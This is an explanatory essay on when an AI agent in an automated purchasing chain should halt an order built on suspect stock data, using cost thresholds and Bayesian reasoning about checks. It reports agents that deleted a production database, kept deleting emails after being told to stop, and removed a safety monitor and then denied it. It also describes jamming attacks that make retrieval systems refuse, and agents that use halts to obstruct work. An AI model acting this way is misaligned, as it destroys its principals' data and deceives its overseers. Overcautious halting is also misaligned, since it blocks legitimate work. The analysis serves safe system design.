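# When an AI agent in an automated chain should halt an instruction built on suspect data

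## The decision an agent faces when its input looks wrong

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (a system that reads and writes text) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop, and the company says the field is converging on this definition. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that queries a database, searches the web, sends an email or makes a bank transfer. The model calls a tool, reads the result, chooses the next step and repeats the process until it finishes the task or gives up.

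Companies often connect AI agents and ordinary programs in an automated chain, in which each step uses the output of earlier steps. For any one agent, earlier steps are upstream and later steps are downstream. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 published templates for n8n, an open-source platform for building such chains with little or no programming. A template starts with a trigger, such as an incoming email or a time of day. Data then pass through logic steps, language models and outside services, and the run often ends in an action, such as sending a message to a customer or adding a row to a database. Only 23% of the templates ran in a straight line. Many of the others branched or looped, but each step in a branching design still depends on the steps before it.

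### A purchasing chain

Suppose a retailer has automated its buying with four agents. A counting agent reads stock counts from the inventory system. A forecasting agent predicts demand and calculates the shortfall. An ordering agent places orders with suppliers, and a paying agent settles the bills. One night the recorded stock of a product drops to a tenth of its previous level. The next morning the ordering agent receives an instruction to buy 40,000 units, far more than it usually buys.

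The instruction looks valid because it names a real product and an approved supplier, and it comes from the forecasting agent, which sends such instructions every day. If the count is right, the order is urgent because the shops will soon run out, but if it is wrong, the retailer will buy a large quantity of goods it already has. The cost of wrongly halting or wrongly placing the order depends on the price, the shelf life and the supplier's terms for returns.

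*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept close to this example, carried out with a large supermarket chain. Flowr's six agents forecast demand, monitor stock, draft purchase orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries to shops and watch for exceptions. None of them makes payments, and a supply chain manager must approve an order before it takes effect. In the four-agent example, nobody approves routine orders, so the ordering agent is the last check before the retailer commits to the purchase.

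The example is realistic because stock counts are often wrong. *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* (Glock, Syntetos and Rekik, 2025) cites earlier studies as showing that the record disagrees with the shelf for 50% to 70% of product lines at any point in time. When the shelf holds more than the record shows, the retailer ends up with excess stock, which is the danger with the 40,000 units. But some mismatches are too small to matter. Glock and colleagues doubt that any retailer would care about a discrepancy of five cans of beans in a shop that sells hundreds. An agent that stopped for every wrong count would stop for most products, so it has to pick out the counts that are wrong enough to make the order a mistake. The base rate, which is the share of all runs in which the data are bad, therefore depends heavily on how wrong a count must be to qualify as bad.

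### What the ordering agent can see

The ordering agent may never see the overnight fall in the stock count, which is the odd figure here. Both days' counts sit in the inventory system, and the agent receives only a product, a quantity and a date. If it has a record of past orders, it may notice that 40,000 is unusually large, but a promotion or a new shop could just as well explain an order of that size.

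This is partly because language models recall details less accurately as the text in front of them grows, so engineers try to keep that text short. Anthropic describes subagents that do part of a job for a lead agent. Each may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Ownership matters too, because the agents in a chain may belong to different teams or companies. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google published in 2025 for delegating work to another agent, is built on that assumption. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating agent gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It sees a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through. The receiving agent has only the message to work from unless the sender attaches more.

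Data also change form as they move along a chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces this through a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, four agents with no malicious intent that together wrote financial reports. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, with no source documents, confidence scores or record of where a figure came from. In the paper's illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst turns that into an 8.3% rise, the writer turns the rise into a sentence about cost pressure, and the reviewer approves the sentence because it fits with the rest of the report.

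Singh and Pawar then planted 346 false figures right after the researcher's step and ran a matching program over each agent's output. The program caught 91.9% of the false figures in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the reviewer's. It had the correct figures throughout, so poor judgement cannot explain the drop. A more sophisticated program could undo some of the arithmetic, but the number it needs to compare has often disappeared by the end of the chain. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 points of accuracy at such handoffs, based on tests that changed one handoff at a time and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed.

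Designers can avoid much of this. The agents in Flowr pass on structured outputs so that later agents have more context, and every purchase order includes the reason for choosing its supplier. A forecasting agent could likewise send the old count, the new count and the time of the reading with the order. In the example it sends only the order, so the ordering agent has to look up anything else.

### Where bad data come from

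Suspect data are inputs that an agent has some reason to think are wrong, stale, corrupted or planted, without knowing that they are. The tenfold fall could be an honest error, such as a clerk leaving off a zero or the counting agent misreading a table. The data could be stale or corrupted, perhaps because the nightly update stopped after one warehouse in ten. A dishonest supplier who wants a large sale could have planted the number, or an attacker could have planted it by hiding an instruction in a document that the counting agent reads. The count may also be right, since a fire, a product recall or a transfer to another depot can empty a warehouse overnight.

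The ordering agent receives the same 40,000 in all these cases, but different checks expose different causes. A recount exposes a typing error, while a broken update may correct itself by the following night. A check helps against a planted figure only if it uses a source the attacker cannot also reach.

Faults also differ in how visible they are. An explicit fault produces a clear signal, such as an error code or a timeout, while an implicit fault is a well-formed output whose content is wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of negative stock counts after a delayed inventory update. This is one of the easier implicit faults to catch, because a one-line rule can reject a negative count. Such a rule can't determine whether a tenfold fall is an error, because stock sometimes does drop that far. The paper also separates transient faults, which a retry can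 clear, from permanent ones, which require another route or an orderly end to the task. In its tests, agents recovered from implicit faults far less often than from explicit ones.

A fault that is clear at first can become vague or disappear as it passes down the chain. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents such cases in a working agent system. In one, a backup model provider reported that its free quota had run out. One layer of software wrapped the response in a generic server error, the next never read the contents, and the last passed on little more than an error number. In another, a summary function counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so the audit showed that every rule held, leaving an agent that reads it with no fault to react to.

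### The range of responses

The ordering agent has more choices than obeying or stopping. From the least disruptive to the most, it can:

1. Carry on. It places the order for 40,000 units, and the paying agent pays when the bill arrives.
2. Carry on and flag. It places the order and sends the retailer's buyer a note that the quantity looks strange. The note is useful only if the buyer reads it before the goods ship.
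3. Retry. It has the counting agent read the stock again. This clears up a reading from the middle of an unfinished update, but a wrong record will return the same wrong number.
4. Check a second source. It compares the fall with the day's sales at the tills, or with the warehouse's delivery log. If the shops sold the usual amount and nothing left the warehouse, the count is probably wrong.
5. Fall back on the last good data. It takes yesterday's count, subtracts a normal day's sales and places a smaller order. Supply continues, but the shops run short if the fall was real.
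6. Pause and ask. It holds this one order, sends the buyer the two counts and the proposed quantity, and waits for an answer.
7. End the run. It places no order and passes nothing to the paying agent, and someone has to start the process again.

An agent halts when it stops before the next consequential action and says why. It may pause until someone answers or end the run for good. An agent escalates when it hands the decision, with the evidence, to a person or a more authoritative system. Pausing to ask the buyer is an escalation, but flagging an order that has already gone out is not, because the agent has made the decision itself.

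The time available to undo an action limits the agent's choice. A supplier may let the retailer cancel an order within a day or so, but money that has left the account may never come back. Such a payment is an irreversible action, meaning one that nobody can undo without unreasonable loss or effort. Deleting the only copy of a record is another.

Ordinary software already has a similar range of responses. Databricks' *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations*, the documentation for a widely used data-processing product, describes how engineers can choose whether an invalid record triggers a warning, is dropped, is quarantined, or makes the whole update fail until a person steps in. The A2A protocol has a state for a task that needs more information before it can continue, and separate final states for failed and cancelled tasks.

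The builders of the n8n templates mostly chose the milder options. Of the 5,383 error-handling points that Tang and colleagues counted, 2,608 set what a step does after an error, such as continuing regardless, and 1,854 made the step try again. Only 111 were steps dedicated to stopping the run with an error. These figures describe what designers build into shared templates, and live chains may stop more or less often.

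### Halting and refusing

An agent can also decline an instruction because the request is harmful. If someone told the ordering agent to buy counterfeit medicine, the order would be unacceptable even if the stock count were reliable. The agent objects to the order for 40,000 units because of the data, so it should place the order once the buyer confirms that the warehouse really is almost empty. To tell the two cases apart, the agent can ask whether better evidence about the facts would remove its objection.

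Software does not always distinguish halting over suspect data from refusing an instruction because of its purpose. Google Cloud's documentation of the A2A states uses "rejected" for an agent that has determined it "can't or won't proceed". If a log shows only this state, a reader can't tell whether the agent doubted the figures or objected to the purpose. Planted data make the distinction slightly less clear, since an attacker does intend harm. But the instruction is still an ordinary one that does damage only because the number behind it is false, so stopping it counts as halting.

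### False halts and missed halts

An agent deciding whether to halt can make two kinds of error. It can halt when the data were sound and it should have carried out the instruction (a false halt), or it can carry out the instruction when the data were bad and it should have halted (a missed halt).

| | The count was right and the retailer needs the goods | The count was wrong and the retailer already has the goods |
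|---|---|---|
| The agent halts | False halt: the order goes out late or not at all, and shops may run short | Correct halt: the retailer avoids a needless purchase |
| The agent carries on | Correct continuation: the goods arrive in time | Missed halt: the retailer buys 40,000 units it does not need |

Some of the seven responses do not fit the table neatly. Retrying and checking a second source only postpone the choice between the two rows. Carrying on with a flag belongs in the lower row, because the order still goes out. Falling back on yesterday's count is between the two, because the agent withholds the large order but places a small one. Even when the data are wrong, halting achieves nothing if the error is too small to change the right order, as when the count is off by five units and the right order is the same either way.

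When the agent has to choose, it can at best estimate the probability that the count is wrong. It halts if that probability is above a set level, called the halting threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false halts but fewer missed ones. The estimates may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often counts turn out to be wrong. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of a hundred counts a 30% chance of being wrong, about thirty of them will be wrong.

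The decision can also involve a monitor, which is a check outside the agent that reads the agent's inputs or steps and can flag or stop a run. In the purchasing chain, the monitor could be as simple as a rule that holds any order more than five times the product's usual size.

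## Arguments for and against letting an agent stop the chain

A rule that holds any order above five times the usual size would stop the order for 40,000 units. It would miss a false count that led to an order four times the usual size, and it would hold a large but correct order before a holiday. The retailer could also let the ordering agent halt on its own judgement. Much of the disagreement over that idea is about how drastic the halt is, since holding one order for an hour is far easier to defend than ending the whole night's run.

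### The case for a halt

Correcting the order costs almost nothing before the ordering agent sends it. A day later, the retailer may owe a cancellation fee. Once the goods have arrived and the paying agent has settled the bill, the retailer has to store them, sell them at a discount or persuade the supplier to take them back. The ordering agent is therefore the last agent that can catch the error before it becomes expensive to fix, even though the paying agent comes after it.

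Safahi (2026) draws on a career in payments to make this argument in *Build the Undo First*. Safahi writes that developers design agents around what the agents can do and often don't record which actions a user could undo. An agent may then treat replying to an email and wiring a deposit as the same kind of step. People hesitate before a nonrefundable booking, and Safahi calls that pause "the most important judgment in the whole sequence". The essay offers no data, but its reasoning suggests that the ordering agent needs a halt before it commits the retailer's money and has little use for one when it looks up a supplier's address.

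The best evidence of a bad count is near the start of the chain, where Singh and Pawar's planted figures were easiest to detect, so an agent that halts just before the purchase may not see it. The counting agent is closer to that evidence but doesn't know what purchase the number will lead to. Halting just before the purchase works much better if the upstream agents attach their evidence to the instruction.

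Sometimes, though, a downstream agent has evidence that no earlier step had. The ordering agent may learn from the supplier that 35,000 units of the same product are already on their way to the retailer. The forecasting agent could not have known this if the inventory system lists only goods that have arrived. Each step that queries a new source is another chance to discover a contradiction, and the retailer wastes that chance if the agent that finds one can only carry on. This argument is weak for an agent that receives only a message.

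Speed is another reason to let an agent stop the chain. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) recounts a company founder's April 2026 report that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with one call to a cloud provider. The headline of the linked news story says this took nine seconds. Nobody can review a step that quickly, so a person can intervene only if the software stops first and waits.

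But Lambert concludes from such cases that the mechanism for stopping an agent should be outside the model, in the program that carries out its tool calls. The problem, Lambert writes, is that "the control and the actor live in the same location". An instruction to be careful is one of many pieces of text that influence the model, and it can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. In another of Lambert's examples, an agent kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, after she told it to stop.

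So the need for speed supports having some automatic way to stop the chain, but it doesn't have to be the agent's own judgement. An outside rule probably works better for actions that a designer can list in advance, such as deleting a database. Such a rule can't do much about the supplier's reply, because no designer will have written a rule for every sentence a supplier might send. A retailer that wants to catch both kinds of problem needs both an outside rule and the agent's judgement.

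The last argument for halting concerns responsibility. Suppose every agent carries on. The counting agent copies the record accurately, the forecasting agent calculates correctly, the ordering agent follows a valid instruction, and the paying agent pays a bill that matches an order. None of them has the job of doubting the count. The retailer's buyer may even assume that all four agents checked it because they all completed their steps.

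Giving the ordering agent a duty to halt helps because it makes one step responsible. If every agent may halt, each can pass a doubtful figure along, relying on a later one to catch it. A named person also has to answer for the agent's halts and missed halts, since the agent bears none of the loss.

### Objections and replies

The ordering agent has little information about the retailer's business and may have no record of the warehouse fire that caused a sudden fall in stock. Emergencies produce unusual numbers, so an agent that halts over them will tend to delay the orders that the shops need most.

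An agent that lacks context can look for it or ask someone who has it, and place the order as soon as the buyer confirms the fire. Lack of context is therefore a good reason to check and ask, but usually not to end the run. An agent that ends the run over an unfamiliar figure is guessing, just like one that places the order without looking. The exception is when nobody can answer in time. If the supplier refuses all returns and the shops have stock for another week, wrongly stopping until morning would do less harm than wrongly placing the order, even if the agent knows very little.

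Asking also has a price. A buyer who receives twenty needless questions a week may start approving them unread.

Stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose the ordering agent plans to replace two small standing orders with the single large one. It cancels the standing orders, then notices something odd about the count and halts, leaving the retailer with no order at all. Larger systems have failed in a similar way. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, software that received an oversized file crashed and took many websites offline. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected over inconsistent airspeed readings and left an unprepared crew to fly by hand.

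Designers can answer much of this objection by choosing where the agent may halt. Databases have long grouped related changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. The ordering agent could finish its checks before it cancels anything, then treat the cancellations and the new order as one unit. If a doubt arises partway through, the agent either completes the unit or reverses the steps already taken, whichever leaves the retailer better off, and then halts.

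Boundaries like these make even a full stop safe. Without them, a pause can do as much damage as a full stop, because either way the shops have no order while the buyer is asleep. A pause also needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when it runs out. Otherwise, if nobody answers the agent's question, the order is effectively cancelled without anyone deciding to cancel it.

Operators object for a different reason. They need to know what their chain will do so that a warehouse can book staff for a delivery and a supplier can reserve lorries. A language model may halt on Monday and carry on with nearly identical figures on Tuesday, and an engineer who investigates will struggle to reproduce either decision.

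OpenAI has a related worry about models that act on their own views. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The passage is about values, whereas a doubtful stock count is a question of fact. Still, an operator might apply the same reasoning and prefer an agent that follows the agreed procedure, even when it could improvise a better one.

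If the operator writes the halt into the procedure, the buyer knows in advance which orders the agent may hold, for how long, and what message will arrive, though not when any one halt will happen. The procedure can prescribe a full stop for a fixed condition, such as an order above a set value with no matching fall in the warehouse's delivery log, because the operator can predict when that stop will happen. Where the agent uses its own discretion, the case for halting is convincing only for mild responses that the operator can absorb, such as a one-hour hold. A chain that always runs to the end can also produce quite unpredictable results from bad data, even though its steps are predictable.

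An agent allowed to stop work can also obstruct legitimate work. It might be overcautious, or it might use halts to pursue an aim that it picked up in training and that its developer did not intend. Even a sincere agent gains a kind of veto if the rest of the chain can't move without it.

Much depends on the scope of the halt. The ordering agent could have permission to withhold its own action on one order, but not to cancel other agents' work, lock the inventory system or set conditions for resuming. The agent has a veto unless the buyer can release the order with one reply, in which case it has only imposed a delay. This reasoning allows a full stop as well as a pause, provided that the agent stops only its own work and a person can restart it. If the buyer releases the order and turns out to be wrong, that is a mistake the retailer is entitled to make.

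### Attackers who want the chain to stop

An attacker may want the agent to halt. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, describes a similar attack, called jamming, on retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model to write an answer. The researchers added a single "blocker" document to the collection. When asked a particular question, the system retrieved the blocker and declined to answer, as if it lacked the information or the answer would be unsafe. The blocker did not have to contain an explicit instruction to refuse.

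Jamming a chain, by tricking an agent into halting it, is easier than ordinary deception. To profit from a false stock count, a dishonest supplier has to get a believable number through every step and into an order. A rival who wants empty shelves before a holiday only has to make the ordering agent doubt the data, and almost any contradiction is enough. Lowering the amount of doubt required to halt makes jamming even easier.

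A careful attacker can avoid making the data look odd. A supplier with access to the stock feed, for example, could lower the count by a few per cent each week, so that each order looked much like the last. The agent would then halt for clumsy errors and crude attacks but miss the skilled fraud.

Part of the answer is that an agent that never halts is no safer, because a rival who can corrupt the stock feed could make it buy 40,000 unwanted units. Halting replaces a bad purchase with a delay, which is a good trade when the purchase is hard to reverse and a poor one when the shops are nearly empty. To limit the delay, the agent can set aside the suspect product and keep ordering the others. It can also report that doubtful figures keep coming from the same feed, which would help the retailer find the intruder.

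These arguments favour graded responses. If one contradiction ends the entire run, an attacker can stop every order by planting a single false record. A full stop makes sense when the agent has reason to think the attacker has compromised the whole feed, because no order built on it is then reliable.

Halting does little against carefully disguised data, because the agent sees nothing unusual. Lowering the threshold until it reacts to changes of a few per cent would stop most legitimate orders, so the retailer needs other defences, such as a physical recount of a random sample of shelves. This is not an argument against halting over honest mistakes, since a clerk who leaves off a zero is not trying to make the number look normal.

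### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI developers publish model specifications, or model specs, which describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that these documents are increasingly important in AI development and governance, but that developers have little independent guidance on how to write them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to halting, although neither company wrote its document mainly for automated chains.

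Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It says that long autonomous tasks can lose a lot of time waiting for a person. It asks Claude to reduce this loss by finding a way to put the question to someone, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing with useful work in the meantime. It also asks for special caution over destructive actions, and says that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. In the purchasing chain, this would mean holding the 40,000 units, asking the buyer and processing the other products while waiting.

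If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic wants such objections to aim at keeping Claude out of the action rather than steering the outcome, which is close to the limit on scope described above. When Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it may report that, and Anthropic much prefers this to a workaround that defeats a safeguard. Anthropic also says that if no person knows a process is still running, Claude may bring it to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before going on.

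Anthropic asks Claude to treat other agents much like colleagues, with reasonable good faith and some guardedness. Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. If an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. It should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irrevocable. For example, if the retailer can't reverse a purchase, a note from the forecasting agent that the buyer has approved the order would not be enough.

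OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". An order based on a false count is one of those situations. The forecasting agent asked for 40,000 units, but the retailer wants only enough stock to keep its shelves full.

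In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the spec line by line. He reports that a model should check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should warn a person who seems to be making a mistake, then leave the decision to them. OpenAI's reason is that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. This is a reason against an ordering agent quietly buying 4,000 units when it was told to buy 40,000, however sensible the smaller number looks. The agent should place the smaller order only if the retailer has approved that fallback, and should report the change.

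OpenAI has also added a rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. If the buyer has put an order on hold, the ordering agent may not get another agent to place it. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, so an agent may not let an absurd order through because it assumes no real retailer would send one.

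In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that a third party could mislead a model into pursuing the wrong objective. OpenAI asked the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Instructions found inside tool outputs had no authority by default. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 edition, which lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk.

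Rules about authority help mainly against hidden commands. If a supplier's document contains the sentence "order 40,000 units", an agent that follows either company's rules should treat it as information. A false stock count contains no command, and the instruction built on it may come from an agent authorized to send it. The ordering agent then has to judge whether the figure is plausible, and both companies give much less guidance on that.

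The companies present caution differently. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For a retailer, it may matter more who can override an agent's caution. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only the Spec can set, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A retailer could therefore tell the agent to accept certain side effects without mentioning them. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that, according to an AI model consulted about it, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. Anthropic attaches no such level to its advice about destructive actions and leaves more to Claude's judgement of the situation.

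Both documents describe intended behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A retailer therefore can't assume that an agent will pause because its developer has asked it to. Neither company gives a number for how much doubt justifies a halt, so the retailer has to work out a threshold from its own costs.

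## Calculating when a halt is worth its cost

To set a threshold, the retailer has to compare the cost of a halt with the loss it prevents. Let p be the probability that the data are bad, L the loss from acting on bad data, and H the cost of a halt, such as the buyer's time and a late delivery. If the agent carries on, the retailer loses L with probability p, so the average cost is p × L. If the agent halts, the retailer pays H whether the data are good or bad. Halting is cheaper when p × L is greater than H, which gives the rule:

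Halt when p > H/L.

If a halt costs $50 and a mistaken order costs $5,000, the threshold is 1%. If a mistaken order costs only $500, because the supplier takes most of the goods back, the threshold is 10%.

A false halt often costs more than a correct one, which may take only a few minutes of the buyer's time. Call these costs H_good and H_bad. Halting then costs (1 − p) × H_good + p × H_bad on average, while carrying on still costs p × L. Rearranging gives:

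Halt when p/(1 − p) > H_good/(L − H_bad).

The left side is the odds that the data are bad. Suppose a hold costs $400 in lost sales when the count is right and $20 when it is wrong (H_bad), and a mistaken order costs $5,000 (L). A hold is worth its cost only if the odds exceed 400/4,980, a probability of about 7.4%. If H_bad is as large as L, halting never saves money.

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard medical version, in which the threshold for treatment depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. The paper warns against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefits and harms.

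The retailer could make a related mistake by using one definition of a "bad" count for p and another for L. If a count is bad only when the error makes the order a mistake, p is small and L is large. If every mismatch is bad, p is large but the average L is tiny. Combining the large p from the second definition with the large L from the first would stop most orders for no reason.

### Chow's rule

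C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition programs, which sort inputs into classes and may decline to classify a doubtful one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states that if a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the program should decline whenever the probability of its best label is 1 − c or less. An agent that treats the data as sound is right with probability 1 − p, so setting c to H/L gives the halting rule, under which the agent declines when p is H/L or more.

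Chow's rule also has an upper limit on p, above which the agent no longer asks. With c at 1%, the agent would place the order when p is below 1%, ask the buyer when p is between 1% and 99%, and cancel without asking when p is above 99%. This assumes that wrongly cancelling is as bad as wrongly buying.

The threshold also shows how many false halts the retailer should accept. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections equals the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the least suspicious orders that the agent halts are sound 99 times out of 100. The retailer breaks even on these orders, because it spends $50 on each of a hundred halts to prevent one loss of $5,000. It gains on the more suspicious ones.

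The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. With a threshold of 1%, it should halt whether p is 5% or 50%. But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for language models that can hand a decision to a person, and prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. They also found that models' own thresholds differ widely.

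### What a flag is worth

Suppose the retailer runs an automatic check on the data behind every order. Bad data occur in 1 run in 1,000, and the check flags 95% of bad runs and 2% of sound ones. In 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and 99,900 are sound. The check flags 95 of the bad runs and 1,998 of the sound ones, so only 95 of its 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, point to bad data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

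(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045.

About 21 out of 22 flags from this seemingly accurate check are false alarms, so a flag is correct only about 4.5% of the time. With H at $50, the agent should still halt on a flag if a mistaken order costs $5,000, which puts the threshold at 1%, but carry on if it costs $500, which raises the threshold to 10%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this calculation to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, about twenty of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such software more than missed intrusions do, and he expected staff to learn to ignore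 its alarms.

The purchasing chain has the same problem. A check that caught every bad run would raise the 4.5% to only 4.8%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 8.7%.

The false-flag rate may also be higher than 2%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the purchasing chain, a flag from a check with those rates would raise the probability of bad data from 0.1% to only 0.24%. The agent should then ignore the flag even if a mistaken order costs $5,000.

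### Paying for a second check

A second check can settle many of these cases. The odds that a run is bad start at 1 to 999. The first check is 47.5 times as likely to flag a bad run as a sound one (95% divided by 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the run, the odds are multiplied by 47.5 again, to about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 69%. Halting is then worth its cost even if a mistaken order costs only $500. If the second check finds nothing wrong, the probability falls to 0.24%, and the agent should carry on even if a mistaken order costs $5,000.

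The second check is worth buying only if its result could change the decision. After one flag, with L at $5,000, carrying on costs $227 on average and halting costs $50. Running the second check and halting only if it also flags the run costs about $14.50, plus the price of the check. Most of the $14.50 comes from bad orders that the second check would miss. The retailer should pay up to about $35.50 for the check, which is the saving over halting. With L at $500, carrying on costs $22.70 and the second check reduces this to $4.20, so the check is worth up to $18.50.

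Pauker and Kassirer described the range in which a test is worthwhile in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a lower probability the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above an upper one the doctor should treat without testing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both limits. Let s be the share of bad runs that the check catches, f the share of sound runs it flags, and k its price. For an agent whose halt costs H either way, the limits are:

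Lower limit: (fH + k) / (fH + s(L − H)).

Upper limit: ((1 − f)H − k) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − s)(L − H)).

For a check that costs $5, the range is 0.13% to 15% when L is $5,000, and 1.4% to 62% when L is $500. A flagged run, at 4.5%, is inside both ranges, and an unchecked run, at 0.1%, is below both, so the retailer should use the second check only on flagged runs. The table shows the cost of each policy over 100,000 runs, assuming the first check is free and the two checks are independent.

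| Policy | A mistaken order costs $5,000 | A mistaken order costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry on | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Halt on one flag | $130,000 | $107,000 |
| Run a $5 second check on flagged orders and halt if it also flags them | $66,000 | $22,000 |

When a mistaken order costs $500, halting on every flag costs more than twice as much as having no check at all.

The same reasoning applies to asking a person a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models ask a question only when the expected improvement in the final choice outweighed the burden of asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it did not need a separate threshold for each task.

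If the agent has several checks for different causes, it also has to choose their order. A classical approximation is to start with the check that has the highest chance of finding a fault relative to its cost. For a doubtful stock count, that might mean reading the update log before sending someone to the warehouse. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) applies this approximation to telephone support. In the paper's fuller telephone workflow, the order mattered much less than making every check.

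### When two checks are really one

The 69% depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If both compare the order with last year's sales, a new promotion will trigger both. If both read the same inventory system, both will miss a record that is wrong but plausible.

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) models this problem in a chain of software agents by assuming that, in some share of cases, all the checkers have the same blind spot and fail together. The same approach works for false flags. Suppose the second check repeats the first one's verdict in some share of runs and is independent in the rest. If it repeats the verdict in one run in ten, two flags mean a 28% chance of bad data. If it does so in half of the runs, the chance is about 8%. If it always does so, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 4.5%.

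Using another company's model for the second check doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

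Overlap can remove much of the evidence that a panel of AI judges seems to provide. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Forecasting errors also overlap. Across 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

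Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping, because a shared blind spot caps their combined reliability (*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, 2026). For the retailer, checking till sales or looking at the shelf would probably help more than having a third language model read the same record.

### How false halts accumulate

A false-halt rate that is tolerable for one agent can be far too high for a chain. If ten agents each independently stop 2% of sound runs by mistake, the probability that a sound run gets through all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The chain therefore stops about 18% of its sound runs.

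At $50 a halt, those false halts cost about $914,000 over 100,000 runs. Even with L at $5,000, the retailer would lose only $500,000 by never halting. One agent that halts on flags already catches 95 of the 100 bad runs, so the other nine can save at most another $25,000. To keep the whole chain's false-halt rate at 2%, each of the ten agents could wrongly stop only about 0.2% of sound runs.

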